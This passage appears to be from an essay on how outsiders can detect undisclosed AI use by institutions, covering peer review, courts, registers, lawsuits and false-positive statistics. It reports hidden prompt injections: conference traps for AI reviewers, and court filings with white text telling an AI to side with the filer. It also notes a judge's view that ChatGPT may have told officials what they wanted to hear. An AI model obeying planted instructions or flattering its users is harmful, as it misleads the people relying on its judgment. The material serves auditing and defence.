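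Many of the others probably never exposed a model to the hidden instruction. Among survey respondents who had used a model for reviewing, under either policy, the most common use was editing or polishing their own text (74%), which does not require giving the model the paper. Agarwal and colleagues had expected to catch only the most careless reviewers, who give the file to a model and copy its answer. They add that the test is not difficult to get around, particularly once people know about it, as they did for almost the whole review period.

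A clean result is therefore only weak evidence that an institution is not using AI to make decisions. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), which proposes the same method for student assignments, likewise does not treat a missing marker as proof that the student worked alone.

Agarwal and colleagues also interpret a hit narrowly, as showing only that the reviewer used a model at some point while composing the review. The reviewer might have read the paper and reached a verdict before asking for a draft. The same search flagged about 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy, which allowed some use, and the organizers took no action on those.

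### The dispute at NeurIPS

NeurIPS also planted hidden instructions in 2026. Its *Main Track Handbook* (2026) sets a narrower rule than ICML's ban, forbidding reviewers from sharing submissions with "any unsanctioned LLMs". The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that several reviewers found the instructions and complained on social media.

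One of them was Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, who wrote that a trap that presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Auer saw the hidden text in the first of the eight papers he had to review, assumed that its authors were trying to cheat, and initially rejected it. He changed his mind only after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading about the practice online. His assumption was reasonable, because some authors do hide instructions asking for a favorable review. A third conference, ICLR, treats such instructions as collusion if they work. Auer worries that other reviewers have rejected innocent authors' papers for the same reason. The NeurIPS committee says it has told reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalize the papers, but that helps only if reviewers contact the committee first.

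Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, objected instead that hidden prompts are a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers and leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved.

Nihar Shah, who helped invent the method and led the ICML effort, takes the other side. He told The Transmitter that researchers had given it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI text without making any effort. The NeurIPS committee declined to discuss its prompts in detail, saying that this would make them less effective. Defenders of the method could add that authors also have to trust reviewers, and that a reviewer who uploads a confidential paper to a chatbot has already broken that trust.

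Atito found the same prompt in all four of her papers, and the telltale phrases included "The claims of the paper", which any reviewer might write. If every paper carried the same phrases, they were not chosen at random, so the k / W calculation would not apply. NeurIPS would have to estimate its false-positive rate from how often people normally write those phrases. The committee may have used a better design than this suggests, but reviewers cannot check while it stays secret.

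### Testing an institution from outside

ICML's organizers had advantages that a rejected applicant lacks. They wrote the rule and supplied the files, and the reviewers had agreed to the ban. Still, insurers, employers and public agencies read documents that outsiders write.

A plaintiff in Connecticut has already used this view as an excuse for hiding prompts in court filings. In July 2026 he filed a motion with tiny white text telling any AI model that reviewed it to agree with him and help reverse a decision by the court's chief clerk. The judge found the text after noticing odd white space on a paper copy, according to Bush and Gray's *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (2026). Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reports that the plaintiff hid more text in later filings and told the court he had meant to act as a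 citizen auditing its AI systems. The court held that he had broken the duty to file in good faith and took away his right to file electronically, according to The Pulse's *Hidden in Plain Sight*. He apparently had no such system to audit, because the court does not use AI to review filings, according to OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026).

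The test was also badly designed. The hidden text asked for a favorable ruling, and if the plaintiff had received one, he could not have known whether an AI or the merits of his motion had produced it. A good test would request something harmless and otherwise very unlikely, such as a randomly chosen phrase.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*, lawyers in Brazil learned that a court was using AI when its system flagged hidden text in their filing, and they had to pay $16,000.

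A harmless phrase would also need somewhere to appear. A peer review is several paragraphs of free text, but an insurer may reply with a standard letter, and an employer often sends only a rejection. The benefits office in the earlier example gives reasons in its letters, so a phrase might appear there, but it would also appear if a caseworker decided the claim and an AI only wrote the letter. Institutions can also defend themselves more easily than reviewers can. At ICML, thousands of reviewers each had to think of taking precautions, whereas an insurer's security team can screen all incoming files for hidden text, and should do so anyway to protect against fraud.

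#### Matched applications

Outsiders could send paired applications instead of using hidden text. Researchers and civil rights groups have long tested employers and landlords for discrimination by sending pairs that differ only in, say, the applicant's apparent race. To look for AI, the two applications would differ in something that affects a machine's decision but not a person's.

Suppose a tester sends an employer many pairs of job applications with equal qualifications. In each pair, one application repeats the exact words of the advertisement, and the other uses synonyms that any recruiter would understand. If wording makes no difference, the two versions are equally likely to succeed when only one gets an interview. The chance that ten such pairs would all favor the exact words is then 1 in 1,024.

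This error rate can also be calculated, but it applies only to the claim that wording affected the outcome. The result would not show that an AI was responsible, because older keyword-search software would produce the same pattern, and a hurried recruiter with a checklist might too. The ICML marker supports a stronger conclusion because a person who hasn't seen the hidden text has almost no chance of writing both phrases.

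A tester could also include an error that any attentive person would notice. For example, a claim form could describe one accident at the top and a different one at the bottom. If the insurer paid the claim without asking about the contradiction, probably nobody had read the form. This comes closer to detecting delegation than a planted phrase does, because it tests whether a person weighed the case. But a tired clerk might also miss the contradiction, and so would a simple program that checks only the policy number and the amount.

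#### Deception and consent

The contradictory form also contains a false statement to an insurer, which may be fraud even if the tester never keeps any money. Fictitious applications are safer where the law already tolerates them. The US Supreme Court, for example, ruled in 1982 that a tester who had been lied to about available housing could sue under the Fair Housing Act, despite never intending to rent. That ruling concerned race discrimination in housing and does not permit false claims to an insurer or a benefits office.

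The safest planted test would use real people and true facts. Volunteers who were going to apply anyway could let a researcher choose at random between two honest ways of wording their application. Nobody would lie to the institution, but one wording might lose a volunteer a job or a benefit, so volunteers would need to know this before agreeing. A hidden phrase, even a harmless one, could lead the institution to reject a genuine claim as tampering.

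Staff have not consented either. ICML's reviewers had at least accepted the ban, but caseworkers have made no such promise to an outside tester. Fictitious applications take up staff time and keep real applicants waiting. If a test detects undisclosed AI use, the blame may fall on a clerk who used software that management supplied. Rejecting a paper at ICML similarly punished any co-authors who had done nothing wrong.

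An institution could consent on its employees' behalf by agreeing to unannounced tests within some period, as shops do when they hire mystery shoppers. A regulator with the legal power to test could do so without that agreement. Either arrangement would remove much of the deception, since staff could know that tests were possible without knowing which files the tests used. ICML's test still caught hundreds of people after the method became public, but an institution with the same warning would need only one engineer to prepare for the test.

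## The view that only records and disclosure duties can settle it

A planted phrase that turns up in a benefits office's letter can suggest that an AI wrote the letter, but a caseworker may already have decided the claim. On the most skeptical view, better tests will not remove this doubt, so the institution has to keep records of how it decides and hand them over. Regulators, legislators and litigators act on something like this view when they demand labels, registers and documents, although hardly anyone defends it as a theory of detection.

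### Labels on market orders

Financial regulators mostly chose to require labels on automated orders rather than try to recognize automated traders by their speed, as researchers do. MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, counts trading as algorithmic if a computer determines such things as whether to send an order, or its timing, price or size, with little or no human intervention. Trading firms must flag these orders so that the exchange can tell which algorithm created each one.

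The reporting rules that took effect with MiFID II in January 2018 come unusually close to recording delegation. When a firm trades for itself or manages a client's money, its report to the regulator has one field for whoever made the investment decision and another for whoever was responsible for carrying it out. Each field can contain a code for a person or an algorithm. If a fund manager picks a share and leaves a program to buy it in small pieces, the report should show a person in the first field and an algorithm in the second. An outsider could not learn this from the order book, because the program might send the same orders if another program had picked the share.

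The public does not see these labels, and the code identifying an algorithm does not show whether it learned from data or follows hand-written rules. The firm fills in the fields itself, and if a person and an algorithm both helped to carry out a trade, the firm determines which was primarily responsible. EU countries must be able to fine firms that break the reporting rules, with a maximum fine of at least €5 million or 10% of yearly turnover, but a regulator has to discover a false entry first.

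The exchange labels that Chakrabarty and colleagues used in India depend on how an order enters the exchange. Private investors who write their own trading programs and connect them to a broker were harder to cover. A February 2025 circular from the Indian market regulator, SEBI, requires these investors to register a program with the exchange only if it exceeds a threshold, which the exchanges initially set at ten orders per second. So even a regulator that can demand labels used speed to decide who must register. An investor's program that reads company reports and picks two shares a day can stay unregistered, although it takes over more of the investor's judgment than a fast program that only splits up a large order.

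### Public registers

Outside the markets, the closest equivalent to a label is an entry in a public register. A 2023 California law requires the state's technology department to list the high-risk automated systems that state agencies use. The law covers systems that "assist or replace" human decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so an agency cannot leave out a system just because a caseworker makes the final decision. But in the department's first survey of nearly 200 agencies, none reported using such a system.

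CalMatters (2025), a news organization that covers state politics, pointed to two agencies whose practices made this hard to believe. The corrections department had been using COMPAS, the prison assessment tool, for at least a decade, according to Johnson. The employment department had used Thomson Reuters software to score unemployment claims for fraud, and over the 2020 holidays it paused benefits for 1.1 million people. About 600,000 of those claims later proved legitimate. The department refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the software, saying the information could help criminals. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, said that even when an agency has a contract for a system, "we don't know how or if they're using it."

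The next year's register listed both systems as in use, so the first survey had a sensitivity of zero as a test for high-risk systems. Johnson reports that the technology department told the legislature it found more the second time because it had evaluated the answers more thoroughly and met with agencies to question them. According to the California Department of Technology, 175 of 182 agencies returned the second survey and four reported high-risk systems. Another six agencies reported systems at first but withdrew them after deciding that they did not meet the definition.

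The second survey had weaknesses too. The department interviewed agencies that had reported a system, so an agency that wrongly answered "no" could escape questioning. One follow-up criterion was whether staff used a system's output for an immediate decision or as part of a broader review. The law covers both uses, since a system that contributes to a long review still assists the decision. The criterion therefore brings back the distinction between advising and deciding. Each agency also makes the final determination about its own systems.

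In CalMatters' *California’s AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026), the researchers Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson write that they requested the data behind the first report and received a single spreadsheet with "no" next to each agency. They also name two known systems missing from the second report. One has led to cuts in home support for disabled people, and the other predicts the "risk" of patients in Medi-Cal, the state's health program for people with low incomes. The law sets no penalty for a false answer, and it exempts the courts, the University of California and local governments.

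Copeland and Glaberson's deeper complaint is that creating a register means accepting automated decisions as normal and building a bureaucracy around them. This complaint is about whether governments should use such systems, so it would apply even to a complete register.

#### The dispute over "a principal basis"

US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI systems under a definition that is easier to avoid. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include an impact assessment, staff training and a chance to appeal, so an agency has less work to do if it classifies a tool as not high-impact.

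In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) accuses the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) of using this definition as a loophole. The memorandum presumed several DHS tools to be high-impact, but DHS classified them otherwise because staff do not rely entirely on the output. One example is a network of border surveillance towers that detects people and alerts agents. DHS explains in its inventory that the AI only signals when something it has learned to recognize comes into view. Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

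Froude is right that a tool can determine a great deal by filtering what people see. But an agent who responds to an alert still has to decide whether to arrest anyone. The tower may therefore be the principal basis for sending the agent but not for the arrest, and a single yes-or-no classification cannot record both facts. The inventory was still useful, because DHS had named the tool and published its reasoning, which allowed Froude to challenge the classification. Nobody could have learned that information by watching the towers.

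Some federal inventories are also thin, and a duty to hand over records is of little use where none were made. A Treasury watchdog looked at five AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and found testing documents for only one, according to *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026). IRS managers said that they had checked their data but had not prioritized documenting how.

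### What lawsuits have uncovered

#### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The clearest proof of undisclosed AI use came from a lawsuit. In early April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and the Authors Guild, which represents writers, sued the next month. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Colleen McMahon (2026), the federal judge in the case, describes the cancellation as the largest mass termination of grants in the endowment's history.

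The case reached discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. According to the Authors Guild (2026), discovery revealed that an official at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, had submitted thousands of grant descriptions to ChatGPT with one standard prompt. Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* quotes the prompt, which began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and asked for a yes or no with a short explanation. The grants flagged as DEI included studies of ancient Jewish texts and of the plastics industry. The lead officials admitted under oath that they had used ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. CBS News adds that DOGE staff acknowledged that they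 had not examined any of the applications.

The cancellations had looked suspicious from the start, because so many at once suggested that nobody had considered each grant. But this was a suspicion of carelessness, and the Authors Guild's account does not mention anyone suspecting a chatbot before discovery. The list of cancelled grants would have been poor evidence of a chatbot, because DOGE also searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal" and "equality", and a keyword search could have picked out many of the same grants.

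Even a court had trouble getting the records. McMahon (2026) recounts in *Opinion and Order* that the government had not reviewed all the relevant files in good faith and that its first set of documents was incomplete. In January 2026 the government produced about 3,700 more documents but withheld or redacted others, claiming legal privilege. The parties were still arguing over 96 documents in February, when the judge rejected all the remaining privilege claims. In one of these documents, the agency's leaders had acknowledged to DOGE that some grants received no individual analysis. The plaintiffs filed the evidence about ChatGPT in March, eleven months after the cancellations, according to ASALH's *ACLS, AHA, and MLA File Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

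McMahon ruled the grant cancellations unlawful in May. Records had already shown that DOGE used ChatGPT, but the chatbot's influence on the decisions was harder to determine. The Authors Guild's chief executive says that DOGE used it to "invent pretextual reasons" for cancelling grants. The judge thought that ChatGPT might have inferred the answer the officials wanted and given it. If so, the officials had largely decided what result they wanted before they had ChatGPT read the grants.

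#### Medicare's approval program

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for older people. Since January 2026, doctors in six states have needed advance approval for certain treatments to be sure that Medicare will pay. Private companies use AI to evaluate the requests under this program, called WISeR. The use of AI was public from the beginning, and the Medicare agency, CMS, says that a human clinician must review every denial. But outsiders did not know how the AI worked, what tests it had passed or how much difference the clinicians made.

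Here, behavior raised suspicion first. Within months, doctors complained of long waits and improper denials. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued in March for records about the program. KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* reports that, according to a supervisor at an Oklahoma radiology practice, reviewers sometimes asked for images already in the patient's file. That complaint bears more directly on whether anyone was weighing the cases. Perhaps nobody had read those files, but a hurried clinician could also overlook the images.

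EFF (2026) released about 1,000 pages in September, and Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced over 800 more in October. The first batch shows that two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. The companies earn money from requests they deny, unless the patient wins on appeal, while a poor quality score reduces their pay by only 5% to 10%. CMS told Virtix in a March letter that the company's "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the program's guidance (quoted in Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*).

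The records also show that response times can mislead. The companies were supposed to respond within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. Someone who expected AI to make decisions faster would have taken the delay as a sign of an understaffed office. The opposite mistake was possible in Ohio. About a month before the launch, the company Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. If it did, a doctor who received an instant approval might have attributed the decision to AI when it involved no assessment.

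After the release of some 1,800 pages of documents, outsiders still don't know what part AI plays in the denials. The documents that EFF lists are mostly contracts, company applications, status reports and letters. Finding out would take case-by-case logs of what the AI recommended and what the clinician then did. Hanson reports that in May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the program "effectively transfers decision-making authority" for some claims to the companies. That finding is about which organization decides, and either a clinician or the software could still be making the decision inside each company.

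#### Federal rules

Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports growing concern that AI will make US agencies' decisions about regulations harder to explain and defend. This concern is about what AI might do, so it is much weaker evidence than the documents in the grants case. Regulations should be easier to examine than grant decisions, because agencies generally have to publish their reasons and respond to public comments, and courts can review the record. But the agency compiles that record, and the grants case shows how much an agency can leave out.

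### What the law requires in December 2026

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization that makes solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people must tell those people and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. In one case, a mobile phone company turned down a customer after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held in February 2025 that the GDPR entitled the customer to an explanation of how the system had used their data. If the company says that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the customer's rights.

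This duty applies only when the decision is solely automated. An employer that wrongly believes its managers make the decisions, like those the ICO found using recruitment software, will not think it has anything to disclose. A broader duty in the EU's AI Act requires organizations to tell people when a high-risk AI system makes or helps make decisions about them. That duty was due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, for some uses until as late as December 2027, so the GDPR is the firmer basis for a demand made now.

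California's register law requires agencies to report their systems to the state, but not to tell the person whose case a system handled. Under separate privacy regulations, businesses have until January 1, 2027 to start notifying people before using technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about matters such as loans, housing and jobs. Johnson reports that a bill to stop state employees from basing decisions solely on automated systems failed in May 2026.

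### Who checks the answers

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the law professors Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argue that regulators and courts should not take an institution's reasons for secrecy at face value. They want an institution's pattern of errors to help determine how much it must disclose. If a system wrongly refuses people much more often than it wrongly approves them, or makes far more mistakes about one social group than another, the law would presume that the institution owes further disclosure unless the institution shows otherwise. The institution might show sensitive details only to a regulator, while telling the public what kind of data the system learned from and how its main parts work.

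Supporters of this view have in mind cases like California's fraud software. About 55% of the claims it helped stop were legitimate, which is a good reason to question the employment department's later insistence on secrecy. But that figure came from a state analysis, and outsiders rarely have comparable data. They may know how many people won on appeal, but many people who are wrongly refused never appeal.

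On this approach, behavior only has to reveal enough bad decisions to justify asking how the institution makes them. This is much easier than proving that an AI made the decisions, and the standard applies whether the cause is a learned model, an old rule or careless staff.

The main objection to relying on disclosure is that the institution reports on its own use of AI, often using its own definition of the term. Outsiders need a way to tell when the report is wrong. In California, journalists doubted the first report because public documents already described systems that it left out. For a newly installed system, there might be no such documents, and the only warning would be a change in the institution's decisions.

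Penalties cannot replace outside checks, because they deter lying only if the chance of discovery is high enough. If a firm gains €200,000 from a false label and faces a €5 million fine, the expected fine exceeds the gain only if the chance of getting caught is above 4%. Behavioral tests too unreliable to support a public accusation could still raise that chance if a regulator used them only to choose whose records to inspect.

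## How often would an audit accuse an institution wrongly?

An inspection that finds nothing does little harm, but if a newspaper accuses an insurer because of a wrong test result, both suffer. The four views first disagree about how often this would happen, and most of the methods described so far come with no estimate.

| Method | Error measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chakrabarty and colleagues: proxies for HFT activity | Correlation with true activity | 68–99% |
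| Goudarzi and Bazzana: labeling orders in Paris | Measured false-positive rate, per order | 8–36% |
| Chen and colleagues: Amazon sellers | None | |
| Assad and colleagues: petrol stations | None | |
| Sheng and colleagues: hedge funds | Estimated false-positive rate, per fund | About 3% |
| ChatGPT outages | None for any single investor | |
| Agarwal and colleagues: planted phrases at ICML | Calculated chance that a given pair of phrases is the planted one, per paper | Below 1 in 10 billion |

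Only the hedge fund test and the planted phrases have error rates for what an auditor would accuse, which is a fund in the first case and a review in the second. The Paris error rate is for single orders, and a trader may send thousands of them a day.

### A thousand agencies

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 agencies, and 50 of them (5%) delegate decisions to AI. Like the hedge fund test, the auditor's test has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 3%. It would correctly flag 30 of the 50 agencies that delegate and wrongly flag 28 or 29 of the other 950. About half of the accusations would be false, even though the test clears 97% of the agencies that do not delegate.

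The result depends heavily on the base rate:

| Base rate | Agencies that delegate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 29.7 | 17% |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 28.5 | 51% |
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 24 | 83% |

A flag multiplies the odds that an agency delegates by the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 60/3 = 20. At a base rate of 5%, a flag raises the odds from 1:19 to 20:19. At 1%, it raises them from 1:99 to 20:99.

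Chess officials face the same arithmetic when they try to catch players secretly using a computer. Regan (2022), a computer scientist who designed a widely used statistical test for cheating, estimates in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* that about one player in 5,000 cheats in person and one in 50 online. If a test is right 98% of the time and 5,000 people take it, it will flag about 100 honest players in either setting. Those 5,000 people would include about one cheat in person and 100 online, so about half of the online flags would be right.

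The 3% is the chance that an innocent agency is flagged. Reading it as the chance that a flagged agency is innocent is a mistake called the prosecutor's fallacy. In November 2023 Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, publicly hinted that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura might have cheated, because Nakamura had scored 45.5 points in 46 online blitz games. Kramnik argued that such a streak was very improbable, but he needed to show that cheating was probable given the streak. In *Kramnik vs Nakamura* (2024), Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov calculated a 99.6% chance that Nakamura had not cheated. Chess.com, which hosted the games, generated nearly two thousand reports on his play and found no cheating, according to *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026).

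Nobody knows the base rate for benefits offices, lenders or insurers. Even for hedge funds in 2023, published estimates range from 2.7% to over 40%, depending on what counts as using AI. NBER reports that AI-driven funds held an even smaller share of US hedge fund assets, about 1.2% to 1.4% from 2022 to 2024. With the test above, 36% of flags would be correct at a base rate of 2.7%, and 93% at a base rate of 40%. An auditor therefore can't say how often an accusation would be wrong without first deciding what counts as delegation.

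Complaints can support the optimistic view if they are evidence separate from the audit's test. If auditors pick agencies because people have complained about instant refusals, rather than at random, perhaps a fifth of those agencies really delegate decisions to AI, and the last row of the table applies. But if the test also measures speed, the auditor has counted the same evidence twice.

#### Why the rate is 3% and not 2%

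The 2% that Sheng and colleagues quote excludes funds that their test flags by chance. An auditor who applied this figure to the 1,000 agencies would expect 19 wrong flags instead of 28 or 29, and would believe that 61% of the accusations were right instead of 51%. The nine or ten agencies flagged by chance would still have to answer the accusation.

### Correcting an adoption estimate

The same errors distort estimates of how common AI use is, but there the auditor can correct them. If π is the true share of users, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then

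flagged share = π × s + (1 − π) × f

and therefore

π = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

The hedge fund test flagged 23% of funds at the end of 2022. With a false-positive rate of 3% and perfect sensitivity, the true share of funds using AI is 0.20/0.97, or about 21%. With a sensitivity of 60%, it is 0.20/0.57, or about 35%. Sheng and colleagues' estimate of 21% therefore holds only if the test catches nearly every fund that uses AI.

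Their survey of hedge funds is too small to show whether it does. If the true share of users was 21%, as the survey found, the test caught about 98% of them. But if it was 38%, the highest share consistent with the survey, the test caught only about 56%.

The false-positive rate may also have changed. If the inflation of 2022 raised it from 3% to 10%, the 23% would correspond to 14% adoption with perfect sensitivity, or 26% with 60% sensitivity.

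The correction works well for the 1,000 agencies. The test flags 58 or 59 of them, and the formula turns this 5.85% back into the true 5%. Chance affects which agencies the test flags, but the estimate would usually fall within about two percentage points of the truth. The auditor could therefore publish a fairly good estimate of how many agencies delegate, but if it named the flagged agencies, half of the accusations would be wrong. This calculation underlies the view that behavior reveals only how common AI use is.

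Even that view is useful only if the base rate is well above zero. If only 1% of agencies delegated decisions to AI, the estimate would be 1%, give or take two percentage points, so the auditor could not tell whether any agency had delegated.

### Requiring two signals

An auditor could choose to accuse an agency only when two signals agree, such as a sudden fall in response times and repeated sentences in the letters. Suppose each signal has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 3%. If the signals are independent, both will appear in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of agencies that delegate and 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09% of those that don't. At a base rate of 5%, 50 of the 1,000 agencies delegate. The auditor would correctly flag 18 of them and wrongly flag about one other agency, so around 95% of the accusations would be right, but the auditor would miss the other 32 agencies that delegate.

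Real signals often share causes. A new manager who wants to clear a backlog may tell staff to work faster and give them a template. New case-management software could have both effects without any AI. Suppose that half of the agencies that wrongly show the first signal also show the second. The joint false-positive rate is then 1.5%, and the auditor makes about 14 wrong accusations alongside the 18 correct ones. Only 56% would be right, hardly better than with one signal. (Delegation may also cause both signals at once, which would raise the sensitivity above 36%, but without ground truth nobody could say by how much.)

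Regan uses floods to explain why dependence between events matters. If each of 100 scattered homes has a 10% chance of flooding within five years, an insurer expects about ten to flood, and it is practically impossible that all 100 will. If the homes are close together, one big storm could flood them all. Moves in a chess game also depend slightly on one another, so Regan lowers his results by 10% to 15% to allow for this. The number and size of price changes at the German petrol stations probably depended on each other more strongly than chess moves do.

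Signals from separate sources help more. Online chess platforms record clicks, switches between windows and the timing of moves, as well as the moves themselves. Regan measures each kind of evidence with a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a result exceeds what one would expect from an honest player. Two independent z-scores combine as

z = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

An honest player would reach a score of 3.5 about once in 4,300 tries. Two such scores combine to 4.95, which an honest player would reach about once in 2.7 million tries.

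An auditor also has to choose the signals before looking at the data. Bollinger and colleagues listed twelve behavioral traces. If an auditor computed twelve independent signals, each with a 3% false-positive rate, and accused any agency that showed at least two, the overall false-positive rate would be 4.9%, which is worse than using a single signal chosen in advance. Regan illustrates the same mistake with a player who wears green sneakers. The sneakers are rare but have nothing to do with cheating, and anyone with a long list of rare traits will eventually find one that fits the suspect.

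### Testing many institutions, and testing them again

When an auditor tests 1,000 agencies with a false-positive rate of 3%, at least one wrong flag is practically certain. Statisticians call the chance of at least one wrong flag across a group of tests the family-wise error rate. The simplest way to limit it is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any wrong flag below 5%, each of the 1,000 tests would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 20,000.

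A stricter threshold lowers sensitivity and mainly prevents false accusations that arise by chance. Tightening the hedge fund test would clear most of the 1% of funds that it flags by chance, but a fund whose own strategy closely resembles ChatGPT's answers might still easily exceed the threshold.

In some settings the Bonferroni correction leaves no usable test. Rao and colleagues found it too conservative for their planted signals. For 10,022 reviews, it sets a threshold of about 1 in 200,000. One of their markers was an opening phrase with 1,200 possible versions, so the chance of an accidental match could be no lower than 1 in 1,200, and a test based on it could never flag a review. They instead designed a test that bounds the error for the whole collection, and it wrongly flagged none of more than ten thousand human reviews.

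An auditor who reads about one strange insurer should ask how many insurers someone checked before finding it, because a large enough group will produce some extreme results by chance. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) describes a screening score for chess players that is centered on 50. About one honest player in 750 reaches 65, so a huge tournament should produce one or two such scores. The odds of a 70 are one in 30,000, but the official tournaments that award prizes generate nearly 100,000 results a year. In 2023 the screening turned up a 75, from a weak player who scored only four points in nine games.

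Testing the same institution repeatedly creates a similar problem. If an agency that doesn't delegate has a 3% chance of a wrong flag each quarter, independent of other quarters, its chance of at least one wrong flag within five years is 46%. The errors may instead keep falling on the same agencies because something permanent about them resembles AI. Fewer agencies would then be wrongly accused, but those agencies would be flagged repeatedly, and each new flag would seem to confirm the earlier ones.

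*Chess Signatures of Play* proposes a test designed for continuous checking. In such tests, a player's score starts at 1, and each game multiplies it by a factor that averages no more than 1 if the player is honest. An honest player's score then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however many games they play. In 400 simulated runs of 46 games, the length of the disputed streak, the test never flagged a player with Nakamura's characteristics. The guarantee depends on a good model of honest play. Such a model can be built from millions of recorded chess games, but nobody has a comparable model of how caseworkers decide housing claims.

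### A rate measured somewhere else

The best-documented failure of this kind comes from social media. Botometer was a popular tool for detecting bots (automated accounts) on Twitter. It gave each account a score from 0 to 1, and researchers often treated every account above some threshold as a bot. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, ran it every day for three months on 4,134 accounts, most of them easy to identify as human or bot. The humans included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and many of the bots described themselves as bots.

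They assumed that 15% of Twitter accounts were bots, reweighted their data to match, and applied an earlier study's threshold of 0.76. The last column below follows from their other figures.

| Accounts | Flagged accounts that were human | Bots missed | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All datasets | 41% | About 80% | About 2.5% |
| German politicians and bots | 76% | About 90% | About 5.5% |

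In the first group, two in five accusations were wrong even though the false-positive rate was only 2.5%. Among the German politicians, the false-positive rate was twice as high and the sensitivity was half as high. A flag therefore multiplied the odds that an account was a bot by less than two, compared with about eight in the first group. A researcher could not have foreseen this from the tool's published accuracy.

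Botometer's creators replied that some of the politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser manually checked the 27 politicians' accounts above the threshold and found one that was partly automated, belonging to a politician whose Facebook posts appeared automatically on Twitter. Most of the others were inactive. The creators had also warned against fixed thresholds, and a later version performed better. But Tagesspiegel Background's *The Social Bot Fairy Tale* reports similar errors from a different check, in which Botometer wrongly flagged 12% of 515 members of the German parliament, 10% of 68 Nobel laureates and 33% of 396 employees of a German news agency.

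Scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 7.4% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the American ones were above the threshold on some days and below it on others, so a researcher who ran the tool a week later could have reached a different verdict on the same person.

An audit of institutions could easily make the same mistake. A test developed on large banks might flag small lenders because they make few decisions and use standard letters, just as Botometer flagged politicians who rarely tweeted. The hedge fund test's 3% comes from American funds before 2021 and may not hold for pension funds, or even for the same funds today. The ICML calculation carries over better because it does not rely on past behavior.

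The remedy is to measure the false-positive rate again on local institutions known not to delegate, such as offices whose procedures an inspector has recently examined. If a test flags none of n non-delegating offices, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 3% would therefore take 100 offices with no flags, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take 3,000.

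### How much proof each use needs

Chess officials already apply different standards of evidence to different uses of a suspicious result. *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* lists three uses: as a hint to officials during a tournament, as support for other evidence, and as proof by itself. Regan's 2025 article sets the threshold for strong support at a z-score of 2.5, which an honest player reaches about once in 161 tries. For judging on statistics alone, it sets the threshold at 5, which an honest player reaches about once in 3.5 million tries.

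Researchers can estimate how common delegation is even when some individual flags are wrong, but they need a sensitivity and a false-positive rate measured in a similar setting, with ranges that reflect the uncertainty in both. The gap between 21% and 35% for hedge funds comes entirely from not knowing the sensitivity. Researchers also don't need to publish names, so a wrong flag doesn't harm any particular institution.

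A regulator can justify a request for information with a test even if half of its flags are wrong. In the main example, a regulator who wrote to the 58 or 59 flagged agencies would reach 30 that delegate. The regulator would have to write to about 600 agencies chosen at random to reach as many. A wrongly flagged agency would lose some staff time answering the request.

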